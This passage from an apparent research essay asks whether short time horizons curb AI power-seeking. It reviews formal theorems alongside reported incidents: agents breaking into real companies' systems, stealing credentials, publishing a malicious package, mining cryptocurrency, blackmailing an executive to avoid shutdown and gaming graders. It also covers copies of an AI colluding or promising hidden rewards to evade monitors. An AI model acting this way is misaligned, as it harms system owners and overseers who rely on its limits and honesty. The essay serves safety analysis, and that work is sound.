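Thorstad raises three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues, none of which depends on the agent's horizon. He argues that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that this is far from showing that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. An agent could also keep its options open in order to save the whales. This objection matters less for the theft of a server, which requires much less power. But a theorem about keeping options open doesn't establish that an agent would steal a server either. That still depends on the conjecture about resources, or on showing that the theft satisfies the copy condition.

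Thorstad next objects that developers could easily remove the supposed threat. They could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else, so by the theorem the agent does best by going there under most goals. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but notes that it gives up counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. The argument works at every discount factor, so Dreamland should attract a hurried agent as much as a patient one, provided that getting in takes no longer than the alternatives.

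Thorstad also doubts that reshuffled goals are informative about real agents. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, training doesn't pick an AI's goals by shuffling rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's objection to reshuffling seems to me the most serious of the three, and it applies equally to short and long horizons.

 

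The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a weaker conclusion than Turner and colleagues. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that disempowering humans would do this, since it could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that tends to keep its options open also won't necessarily try to make them as secure as possible. A short horizon should weaken the tendency, because an option has no value to an agent that won't have time to use it.

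Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* does not use discounting. His agents move through a decision tree with a finite number of choices and care only about the final outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If the better position extends the range in every direction, as an all-purpose resource might, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and would accept a small risk to get it.

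In this framework, a deadline is the point where the tree ends. Waiting matters only if it makes some outcomes unreachable.

Tarsney also proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, which guarantees success, to the second, which gives it a 92 percent chance. An agent that wants a single outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent. The agents differ in how many outcomes satisfy them, and having less time doesn't determine which position an agent prefers.

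Power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require a very large sacrifice. Tarsney is considering AI systems with superhuman abilities, and expects these predictions to be much less useful in a world where many agents limit one another's power. An agent with a few hours left is unlikely to gain that much power over the world. But if it cares only about its score, as Cotra's imagined model Alex might, being able to edit that score would give it nearly absolute power over everything it cares about.

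## What AI agents have done in short tasks

The theorems concern agents that act optimally for randomly drawn goals. Real AI agents are trained language models working on tasks set by others, often for only a few hours. Several have taken access, computing power or data that nobody gave them. In most cases that developers have described in detail, the agent did this after the intended method of doing its task had failed. There is much less evidence about the role of deadlines.

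### Two early cases

OpenAI's system card (safety report) for its o1 model describes a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to break into a test machine and find a secret piece of text, the flag (OpenAI, 2024). The test machine failed to start, but a configuration mistake let o1 reach the software that managed the test machines. The model used this access to look for the fault and, when it couldn't repair the machine, started a new copy that printed the flag, which completed the task. OpenAI considered this harmless and typical of ordinary system administration, but also saw elements of instrumental convergence in it, because the model had gathered more resources once its goal proved impossible.

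In the same year, Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs machine-learning experiments, sometimes responded when an experiment ran past its time limit by editing the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A time limit hardly constrains an agent that can edit it. Extending the limit served the task, but it is doubtful that this counts as seizing a resource, because editing experiment code was the system's job and nothing in the code and prompts that Sakana released marked the limit as special.

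### Break-ins during security exercises

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no prompt specified which systems the model could attack.

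| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model took | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software repository | Login credentials, which it used to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target machine shut down after 24 hours | Files from unrelated systems, and control over one of them | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
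| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, about 1,800 actions failed to find the flag | User records from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Administrator access and more passwords | It used up its allowance of text |

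None of the stolen access led to a flag in the transcripts that Anthropic analyzed. The research model's case also shows that a deadline may do little to stop an agent. After its target shut down, the model could no longer complete the exercise as intended. It looked for the machine elsewhere, decided that neighboring systems belonged to other contestants, and broke into them.

Mythos 5 came closest to the kind of reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom described. It had read that someone at the fictional company would install a software package that didn't exist yet, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, and the model thought it needed a phone number to get the address. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. After a brief, unsuccessful search for money, it found a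 free email service instead. It looked for money only to complete the next step of its plan, as we would expect of an agent with a fixed target.

Mythos 5 spent about three quarters of the run's 1,881 actions getting the package published. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that examine new packages, and one of them leaked the credentials that Mythos 5 used. The repository removed the package within an hour. So a current model can get into a stranger's database in at most about a day and a half, which supports the claim that an agent with a goal due in days may have time to take resources. The run doesn't show that an agent can also use those resources for its task in that time, because Mythos 5 didn't manage to.

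Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, comprising six runs. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four. But few of the runs searched can have combined an open connection with a task that the model couldn't finish inside the exercise. When Anthropic recreated that combination in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The overall rate is probably low more because the opportunity rarely arises than because of how the models respond to it.

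During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a larger break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from July 9 to 13. The agents reached internal credentials, a database, some source code and five customer datasets that appeared related to the benchmark. If the agents were looking for the answers to their test, the datasets would have helped them directly with the task, and the credentials would have been a way to reach the datasets. OpenAI has since deactivated one of the models involved, a research prototype it never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

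Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27, before the July breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents in the July breach also got into the accounts of users of other services. Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, each involved a single model working alone.

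### Training and ordinary work

Agents are encouraged to take passwords in a hacking exercise, so these incidents may exaggerate what agents do in other work. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case from the training of ROME, an agent built for programming and other multi-step tasks. A firewall detected attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an intruder or a configuration mistake, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The developers then matched the traffic to episodes in which the agent had run the code responsible. It had diverted graphics processors to mining and, in one case, opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine.

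ROME wasn't asked to mine cryptocurrency and didn't need to for its tasks. *Let It Flow* calls such behavior an instrumental side effect of using tools, but "instrumental" seems the wrong word, because mined coins wouldn't have helped ROME complete its tasks. The mining also took processors away from training. This is the clearest case of an agent taking computing power, but it is also the weakest fit for the argument that agents acquire resources as a means to their ends.

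NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 searched for stored credentials and copied them between machines to restart a job, without the user's authorization. According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI attributes this behavior to the model's persistence, which increases when it reasons for longer and increases further when its instructions emphasize persistence.

OpenAI found that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized transactions or gain excessive access in simulated browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI figure that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for Astra. But it also reports that Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers in independent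 evaluations and created fake identities, so its score of zero on one test evidently doesn't carry over to every other situation.

### Experiments with time pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models under several kinds of pressure, including time pressure. Each model had a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it. The safe tool always returned an error, and the instructions explicitly warned against using the other because of the harm it would do. A model that hadn't used the harmful tool after up to 12 turns received a message that increased the pressure, then got up to 12 more turns. This could repeat until the model had received 12 messages. Under time pressure, deadlines could range from more than six months away to less than an hour away.

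The models used the harmful tool in an average of 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and 46.4 percent with time pressure. The experiment can't establish that tight deadlines alone caused this increase, because the messages also described growing losses from delay, closer monitoring and more generous resources, and they came from increasingly senior people. Models under pressure also had up to 156 turns in which to break the rule, instead of 12. Without a group that received neutral messages over the same number of turns, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the pressure and how much from the extra turns.

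The timing of the harmful choices also suggests that tight deadlines did not have a large effect. Averaged across models and all six kinds of pressure, 58 percent of these choices came before the second message, when the pressure was mildest. Less than 7 percent came after the last four messages had begun to arrive. Some decline was inevitable because each test ended once the model made a harmful choice, but many models clearly did so without an imminent deadline.

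Time pressure was also no more effective than most other kinds of pressure at getting models to break the rule. The averages for the other five kinds ranged from 42.8 percent to 49 percent. Offers of more influence, authority and recognition had the lowest average, though an agent with long-term ambitions should have found them especially attractive. The two most restrained models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, were most likely to break the rule when they were short of time or computing resources. For o3, the rates were 12.6 percent under time pressure and 11.9 percent when resources were scarce, compared with 8.5 to 10.5 percent under other kinds of pressure. We would expect this if the models used the harmful tool to finish the task, though the differences are small. Only 35 of the benchmark's 979 scenarios are in its category for acquiring computing resources, so it mostly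 measures rule-breaking in general.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Models from several developers often blackmailed him, using the affair as leverage to avoid shutdown. Because the deadline came with a threat to the model itself, the experiment doesn't show what a deadline does on its own. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, compared with about 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested.

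None of these experiments holds the task fixed and changes only the deadline. A better test would give an agent a legitimate method that works and the ability to use another team's server without permission, and vary only the time available, from an hour to a month. It could then vary when someone checks the server's records. Under the paperclip model, theft should become less common when the check comes long before the deadline. The closest result is GPT-5.2's last-turn escalation in the simulated nuclear crises, but the certainty of defeat may explain that escalation equally well.

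### Why the agents did it

Misunderstood instructions explain some of the behavior. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the transcript from points during the incident, with and without changes to what the model saw. The model acted against the real site in 69 percent of unchanged replays. Evidence that the company was an established business made almost no difference. A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without altering anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

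Mythos 5 is harder to excuse in this way, because it kept describing the real internet as a simulation although most of the evidence indicated that it was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the output of each action on its own, judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such signs about 1 percent of the time. When Anthropic added more evidence that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention that they might be real but no less likely to continue. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to publish it.

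Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased toward finishing the task. It also found signs of doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers this evidence weak because the methods can give false readings. Anthropic is more definite about the model's general behavior in the Mythos 5 system card, which reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal evidence indicates it is aware of transgressing as it does so.

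Another Anthropic experiment suggests that habit or momentum played a large part. A reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when three of the model's own turns came after it. An agent that had carefully weighed the rule against the benefits of breaking it should not have changed its mind so quickly.

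Training that rewards finished tasks could produce this kind of momentum, and OpenAI's explanation in terms of persistence is consistent with this. But Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs. If those runs were rewarding it, it should have become more frequent as training went on, but it didn't. More training aimed at good behavior reduced it. Reward explains ROME's behavior even less well, because it isn't clear how mining could have improved the agent's score.

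The Claude models also did things that habit alone doesn't explain. Mythos 5 worked backward from a package to an account, an email address, a phone number and money, which looks like planning. The research model responded to a better alternative, as a planner would. Anthropic replayed its transcript with an added instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. In replays that started when the model found its target gone, it always gave up within four turns. In replays that started later, after it had spent a long time considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

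The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit as soon as it realized it had cut off its target, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. In Carlsmith's terms, both models' best options without going rogue had become very poor, and being able to quit improved them. The instruction in the replays offered an exit and promised not to penalize its use, so we don't know which of these mattered more. Either way, a working exit would be an easy precaution for developers, especially on tasks that may turn out to be impossible.

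Role-play makes the simulated experiments hard to interpret. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their 30 percent rate may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do to a real company. This doubt doesn't apply to ROME's mining or GPT-5.6's use of credentials, which took place on real machines outside any fictional exercise.

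I think the models did plan, but mostly about how to continue the task and much less about whether they should. This planning is weaker than the deliberate comparison of options in the argument for seizure, but it may be no less dangerous to the server's owner.

### Seizure without compounding

Most of these cases are small seizures of passwords, access or processors, and they generally took hours or days. None clearly shows compounding. ROME's mining comes closest because it turned computing power into something that could buy more of it, but *Let It Flow* describes no such purchase. Mythos 5 used one set of credentials to reach another system, but it was pursuing a single flag and wasn't accumulating resources. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised might count as a small investment if building it saved them time later.

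AI agents can invest, as the best run in CEO-Bench showed, but an exercise lasting 34 hours leaves little time for any investment that takes days to produce a return. We would therefore expect the absence of compounding both from hurried agents and from patient ones that had no opportunity to continue. Concealment would be better evidence of a longer plan. Anthropic found that Claude did not try to hide its actions in any of the four incidents, although a model that believed it was in a simulation would have had little reason to hide them.

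## Whether a short limit on what an AI cares about holds

A short time horizon restrains an AI only if the horizon is as short as its developers believe. They may misjudge how far ahead training taught the AI to care, or give it a goal with no end date for a task that has one. The horizon may also lengthen after training, while the AI is in use.

### Two concepts of an episode

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit a developer chooses to reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, nothing that happens afterward can affect any update to the model, so the incentivized episode can last at most six months and may be much shorter.

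The period a developer calls an episode often matches the incentivized episode, but the developer can't assume that it does. Carlsmith imagines a developer who calls each day an episode, and an agent that can either take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If training pressures the agent to give the units away, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

Whether a short limit holds depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) that Carlsmith describes, simple policy gradient methods, which strengthen actions that lead to reward within the episode, learned to take the unit. Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action, sometimes learned to cooperate by giving the unit up, even when the algorithm ignored reward on later days. Of five agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces, two cooperated almost 90 percent of the time.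 This can happen because the algorithm credits each day's reward to that day's action. During a long run of cooperation, the agent receives 10 units a day from its own earlier gifts, so cooperation appears to yield 10, whereas defection appears to yield only 1 during a long run of defection.

Selection among whole models can also lengthen the incentivized episode. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrifices points in early games to play better in the last one is more likely to be kept, even though the developer calls each game an episode. Carlsmith thinks such selection may be much weaker than the direct updates, and recommends examining the details of a training process and experimenting on it.

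A developer who correctly identifies the incentivized episode knows what training pressures the model to care about, but the model may still learn to care about what happens after the episode. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. If this goal leads to the same actions during those ten minutes as wanting coins only within that period, both goals earn the same reward, and training does not directly favor the shorter-term one.

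### A record that nobody may ever change

A short task can also create a permanent goal. In Carlsmith's example, a model cares about the reward for some piece of work in a way that makes it want a number in a database never to be edited. The work might take an hour, but someone could edit the number at any time afterward, so the model has a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely. Carlsmith considers this model close to an on-episode reward seeker, but not actually one. The two could look identical in training, since a number that stays high forever must also be high when the episode ends.

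The break-even formula for fixed targets shows how much the missing end date matters. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each month that someone lowers the number, and an AI in control of the database could cut this to 0.1 percent. Suppose also that if the AI tries to take control and fails, people will certainly correct the record.

| How long the number must stay unchanged | Chance without seizure | Chance after a successful seizure | Break-even chance of success |
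|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 99.93% | 99.997% | 99.94% |
| One year | 78.5% | 98.8% | 79.4% |
| Ten years | 8.9% | 88.7% | 10.0% |

The target is the same single number in every row. An AI that cares about that number for a day would attempt a seizure only if it were almost certain to succeed, while one that cares about it for ten years should accept a one-in-ten chance of success.

An agent that keeps checking a finished result, like Bostrom's paperclip counter, has a similar but weaker motive. Its checks can only remove the doubt that remained when it finished, while a guard faces a new risk every month and so has much more to gain from resources that last. The checking may also go on past the deadline. An agent that wants to have submitted a correct proof by five o'clock can stop at five, but one that wants the proof to be correct, with no date attached, could keep checking it overnight.

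Carlsmith warns developers to be careful about editing an old episode's rewards, because this could train a model to prevent such edits. Lowering a score months later as a penalty for tampering makes tampering less attractive to an AI that cares about the final score, but it also gives that AI a reason to spend those months hiding what it did.

### Reward for whom?

A reward seeker can also care about other copies of the same model. A 2026 analysis distinguishes on-episode reward seekers from beyond-episode reward seekers, which want high reward for a broader self, such as every copy that shares their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A beyond-episode seeker is essentially a schemer. It would probably cooperate with other copies in a takeover and might hide its motives so that developers keep using the model.

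An AI's concern can extend to other copies of itself without extending further into the future. For example, it could care about the reward of every copy running today and about nothing that happens tomorrow. Such an AI might help another copy steal a server today but would have no reason to protect its goals from next week's training.

Several features of training could encourage the broader concern. The text that models learn from usually refers to an AI by a single name, and developers train a consistent character across conversations. When a model first starts to pursue reward, it may therefore identify with the model as a whole. In one experiment, researchers asked a model they had trained to cheat to write instructions for a cheating detector. The model tried to weaken the instructions, although nobody would use the detector in that episode. This is weak evidence, because the researchers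 had made the model cheat deliberately.

Training discourages an AI from caring about other episodes when acting on that concern lowers its reward in the current one. For example, some developers train a model to confess, in a separate episode, how it did an earlier task. A model that cares about other episodes might hide a successful cheat so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited, and it would then lose reward for the dishonest confession. A similar conflict arises when copies of a model work on shared code and each is scored on its own part, because helping another copy takes time away from that part. However, current training mostly keeps episodes separate, so this pressure may be weak or absent.

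A beyond-episode seeker might instead respond to the pressure by acting like an on-episode seeker until training is over. It already has much of the knowledge it would need, because it has to understand the scoring process. But this might not work, because the two motives are so similar that a small change in what the AI regards as itself could turn one into the other. The AI would also be constantly tempted to cover for other copies, since doing so immediately gets it some of what it wants. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, gives up little by waiting, because it can't get many paperclips during training.

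For reward seekers deployed in the near future, the analysis tentatively gives these probabilities:

- 55 percent for on-episode seekers;
- 25 percent for beyond-episode seekers that protect their goals during training;
- 20 percent for beyond-episode seekers that do not.

The on-episode type is more likely, mainly because near-future models probably won't be good at protecting their goals, their sense of self seems easy to change, and their training will probably involve some interaction between episodes. Even so, the odds that a model known to seek reward cares about nothing beyond the episode are only slightly better than even.

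### What experiments on reward-seeking measure

Reward-seeking is hard to detect by watching a model, because a model that aims to please its grader, the process that scores its work, usually behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

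The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 other coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader over users and developers more often as training went on, while its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

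The results are good evidence that this training run made o3 more responsive to its grader, but they don't show how far ahead o3 was looking. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. An on-episode seeker, a beyond-episode seeker and a schemer could all have broken the promise. The experiment might distinguish them if the documents said that breaking a promise today would raise the scores of other copies next week, because an on-episode seeker should ignore that information.

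Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

Other researchers are trying to explain why training makes such motives more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread or decline. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to reach the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Both address how common a trait becomes, not how long a reward seeker's concern lasts.

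However, the same kind of analysis suggests how concern for a longer period could spread without earning any reward itself. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a simple artificial agent whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. The actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. This trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated.

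Suppose that 10 percent of a model's attempts at a task show some concern for the distant future, and that these attempts also tend to include more careful planning. If each round of training makes them 10 percent more likely relative to the others, their share rises to about 43 percent after 20 rounds. If the concern instead wastes effort and each round makes these attempts 10 percent less likely relative to the others, their share falls to about 1 percent. Whether a short limit survives training may therefore depend on which other behaviors occur alongside a longer concern.

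### How a short concern can lengthen in use

Developers usually examine a model's motives before they deploy it, but those motives may change afterward. Redwood Research considers a deployment in which nearly every copy has a short-term goal but one copy acquires an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a copy, a million runs have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

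An ambitious assignment could make a short limit on what an AI cares about more likely to fail. A copy of the AI told to advance a whole research program has a mandate to make large changes to its surroundings, and if the task is too hard to do honestly, it may start to cheat or lie. Once it has covered up one problem, it has more to lose if people find out, so it may hide the cover-up too. Each step serves the current task, but the copy gradually acquires an interest in what investigators will discover next month.

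A reward seeker may also be deployed with no further training and discover that nobody is scoring it. During training it could pursue a high score without asking what it really wanted. Without a score to pursue, it might behave as if it were still in training, fall back on other motives, or think about what to want instead. Redwood Research considers the outcome of such reflection highly unpredictable.

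Copies of an AI can influence one another through memory files, chat channels and shared code. Redwood Research expects long-term goals to spread more easily this way, because a copy that cares about next year has a reason to recruit others, while a copy that cares only about its current score has no reason to spread or defend that attitude. A trait has spread among copies before, though the case did not involve long-term goals. For a time, the chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X, after an odd character trait had propagated through what the model read.

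How far a goal spreads depends on how many copies each affected copy converts. If the average is 0.8, an outbreak reaches about five copies in total before it dies out. If the average is 1.2, it can keep growing until something stops it. As long as the average stays well below one, a developer doesn't need to block every message between copies. Redwood Research recommends limiting the channels that people can't read, monitoring the rest, and continuing to audit models during deployment. It also proposes a new safety test in which a team playing a hostile AI controls only a small fraction of a model's actions and tries to cause a failure elsewhere.

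### Promises of later reward

An ambitious copy of an AI might not have to change the other copies' goals if it can promise them reward, perhaps in a message hidden in shared memory. Redwood Research thinks they would believe such a promise as long as the takeover looked feasible, because whoever controls the scoring can raise a score with almost no effort.

Whether a short-term agent should accept depends on the same ambiguity as in the database example. An agent that wants a high score before midnight should ignore an offer to raise its score next year, but one that wants tonight's work to end up with a high score, whenever somebody enters it, should consider the offer. Suppose the second agent expects 80 percent of the maximum score if it reports a plot. If it keeps quiet, it has a 70 percent chance of getting the maximum because the plot succeeds, and otherwise it gets 60 percent. Its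 expected score is therefore higher if it keeps quiet, at 88 percent, even though it cares only about one evening's work.

The conspirators might not have to make an offer. An AI could reason that whoever ends up in power will probably reward those who helped, since doing so is easy. Redwood Research considers this plausible but quite uncertain. It matters most when one copy of a model monitors another. A reward-seeking monitor normally has no reason to protect the copy it is watching, because it earns reward by reporting misbehavior. But it would have a reason to stay silent if it expected the other copy to take power and reward it for its silence.

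One proposed defense is to train several copies of an AI in situations that look identical but whose rewards come from different people, then deploy only the copy that learned from the developers' rewards. This is meant to make the deployed AI respond to its developers' incentives and ignore everybody else's. Developers have also begun to test for unwanted cooperation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company checks whether agents carry out unauthorized requests from other agents, and that it is still extending its evaluations to longer interactions. An agent that refuses a plain request might still accept a bribe, so tests should include both plain requests and bribes.

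### Why a limit might hold

None of this makes it inevitable that an AI will come to care about the longer term. Carlsmith points out that training discourages a model from giving up reward during an episode for a benefit after it, however long the episode is. No training process could punish a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion. Thinking about the distant future also uses reasoning that could have gone into the task. Since many useful jobs are short, developers could do a lot of training without rewarding results that take months to appear.

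Some evidence suggests that a motive can stay confined to the kinds of situations that produced it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated and hacked freely on graded tasks. On other tasks it behaved no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape to the internet. But the researchers could get it to do these things when they told it that they would grade its response and made the grader clearly visible. The limit was on the kind of situation, so the study provides little evidence about whether a limit on time would be equally firm.

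Continuing to train an AI during deployment could help keep it concerned only with the short term. The AI would still have a score to pursue, so it would have less reason to question its goals, and training would tend to remove behavior that lowered the score. But developers might score each action by how much it contributes to the success of the whole deployment. Redwood Research points out that the AI could then come to treat the deployment as one long episode and make all its actions work together.

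Demand for AI that can do longer tasks is the main threat to the argument from training. Carlsmith thinks a model trained on month-long episodes is somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond an episode, because it gets used to predicting and weighing distant consequences, though he admits his intuition here is partly hazy.

When a goal takes a year to reach, such as raising a company's profit, developers can't wait for enough results to train on, so they may reward actions that look likely to achieve it. If this works, the model cares about results long after its training episode ends, as its developers intended. They may not be able to tell exactly which long-term goal they have instilled, because a plan that raises profit honestly and one with harmful side effects can look the same in the first week.

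### Dividing work into small tasks

Developers could try to keep episodes short by giving each agent a small part of a large project. Redwood Research contrasts an AI that has to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities" with many separate agents that each have to make one part of training more efficient, using a small share of the budget. An agent with a small task and budget has fewer opportunities to gain from an ambitious seizure of resources. If it cares only about its own score, it also has little reason to join a seizure that benefits the other agents.

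The drawback of splitting a project among agents is that they collaborate less well, much as bureaucracy makes large organizations inefficient. Some of the loss comes from handovers. If a 40-hour project has ten parts and each handover takes half an hour, the handovers add 5 hours. With eighty half-hour parts, they add 40 hours, which doubles the total. The rest comes from incentives, because an agent scored only on its own part has no reason to warn another agent that their parts won't fit together.

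Developers could fix this by giving all the agents a shared score for the finished project, but that would recreate the long episode they were trying to avoid. Detailed notes would make handovers quicker, but they would also let an ambitious copy influence its successors. The right size for a task therefore depends on how much coordination the project needs and how well people can inspect what passes between the agents. Redwood Research thinks AI companies might accept the loss of efficiency if they saw enough serious misbehavior from agents with ambitious assignments.

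Small tasks offer much less protection against small thefts, which may take only minutes.

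## Patient and hurried actors competing for influence

When a hurried agent seizes a server, it usually takes it from an owner with much longer-term plans. Patient owners have time to grow their resources, but hurried rivals have less reason to hold back. Which of them ends up with more influence depends largely on how well the owners can protect their property.

### Copying an unaligned AI's strategy

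In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a future in which people have AI systems that serve their goals but must compete with unaligned AIs, which have goals of their own. He starts with a world where unaligned AI controls 1 percent of resources and humans control the rest. We might hope that humans would then get to use at least 99 percent of the universe's resources as they like. Jessica Taylor had argued for this conclusion by symmetry. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI.

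Taylor's argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" a strategy means copying it, and influence is flexible if its owner can use it for many purposes. For example, if an AI earns money to build paperclip factories, people with aligned AI can earn money in the same way and spend it on something else.

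Wei Dai objected in a reply to the post that people may not be able to copy a strategy too complex or subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that they wouldn't have to understand it. Their AI would learn from an even smarter one that knew everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful, and the user would only have to want flexible influence and continued control over it. This answer assumes that people can align such an AI. Christiano also conceded that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would increase its share.

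Wei Dai also noticed that people were using the name for two different claims. One is that humans can get a similar amount of influence. The other adds that this influence would be enough for an acceptable outcome. The first can be true and the second false when a strategy damages the thing everyone is competing for, since humans could copy the strategy, keep their share and still lose most of what they wanted.

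### When property is secure

Christiano suggests allowing for differences in time preference by counting only the part of each actor's preferences that concerns the long term. An actor that cares less than average about the long term then counts for less. He thinks this may give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage but doesn't change the basic argument.

Suppose people hold 99 percent of resources and the AI holds 1 percent. If people spend half of their resources on the present and the rest on the long term, while the AI spends everything on the long term, the human share of long-term influence falls from 99 to 98 percent. If people spend nine tenths on the present, it falls to about 91 percent.

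However, the loss happens only once if people set the long-term portion aside and never touch it. They might instead reweigh the present against the future every year. In a standard economic model, where every doubling of spending is worth the same to the owner, someone with a yearly discount factor γ saves a share γ of their wealth each year and spends the rest. If γ is 0.99 for the AI and 0.9 for people, and both earn the same return, the AI's wealth grows 10 percent a year relative to theirs. An AI that started with 1 percent of all wealth would own half after about 48 years.

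Secure property therefore favors patient owners, including patient AIs. An AI that cares about nothing after Friday is no threat in this kind of competition, because it would have spent all its resources by then.

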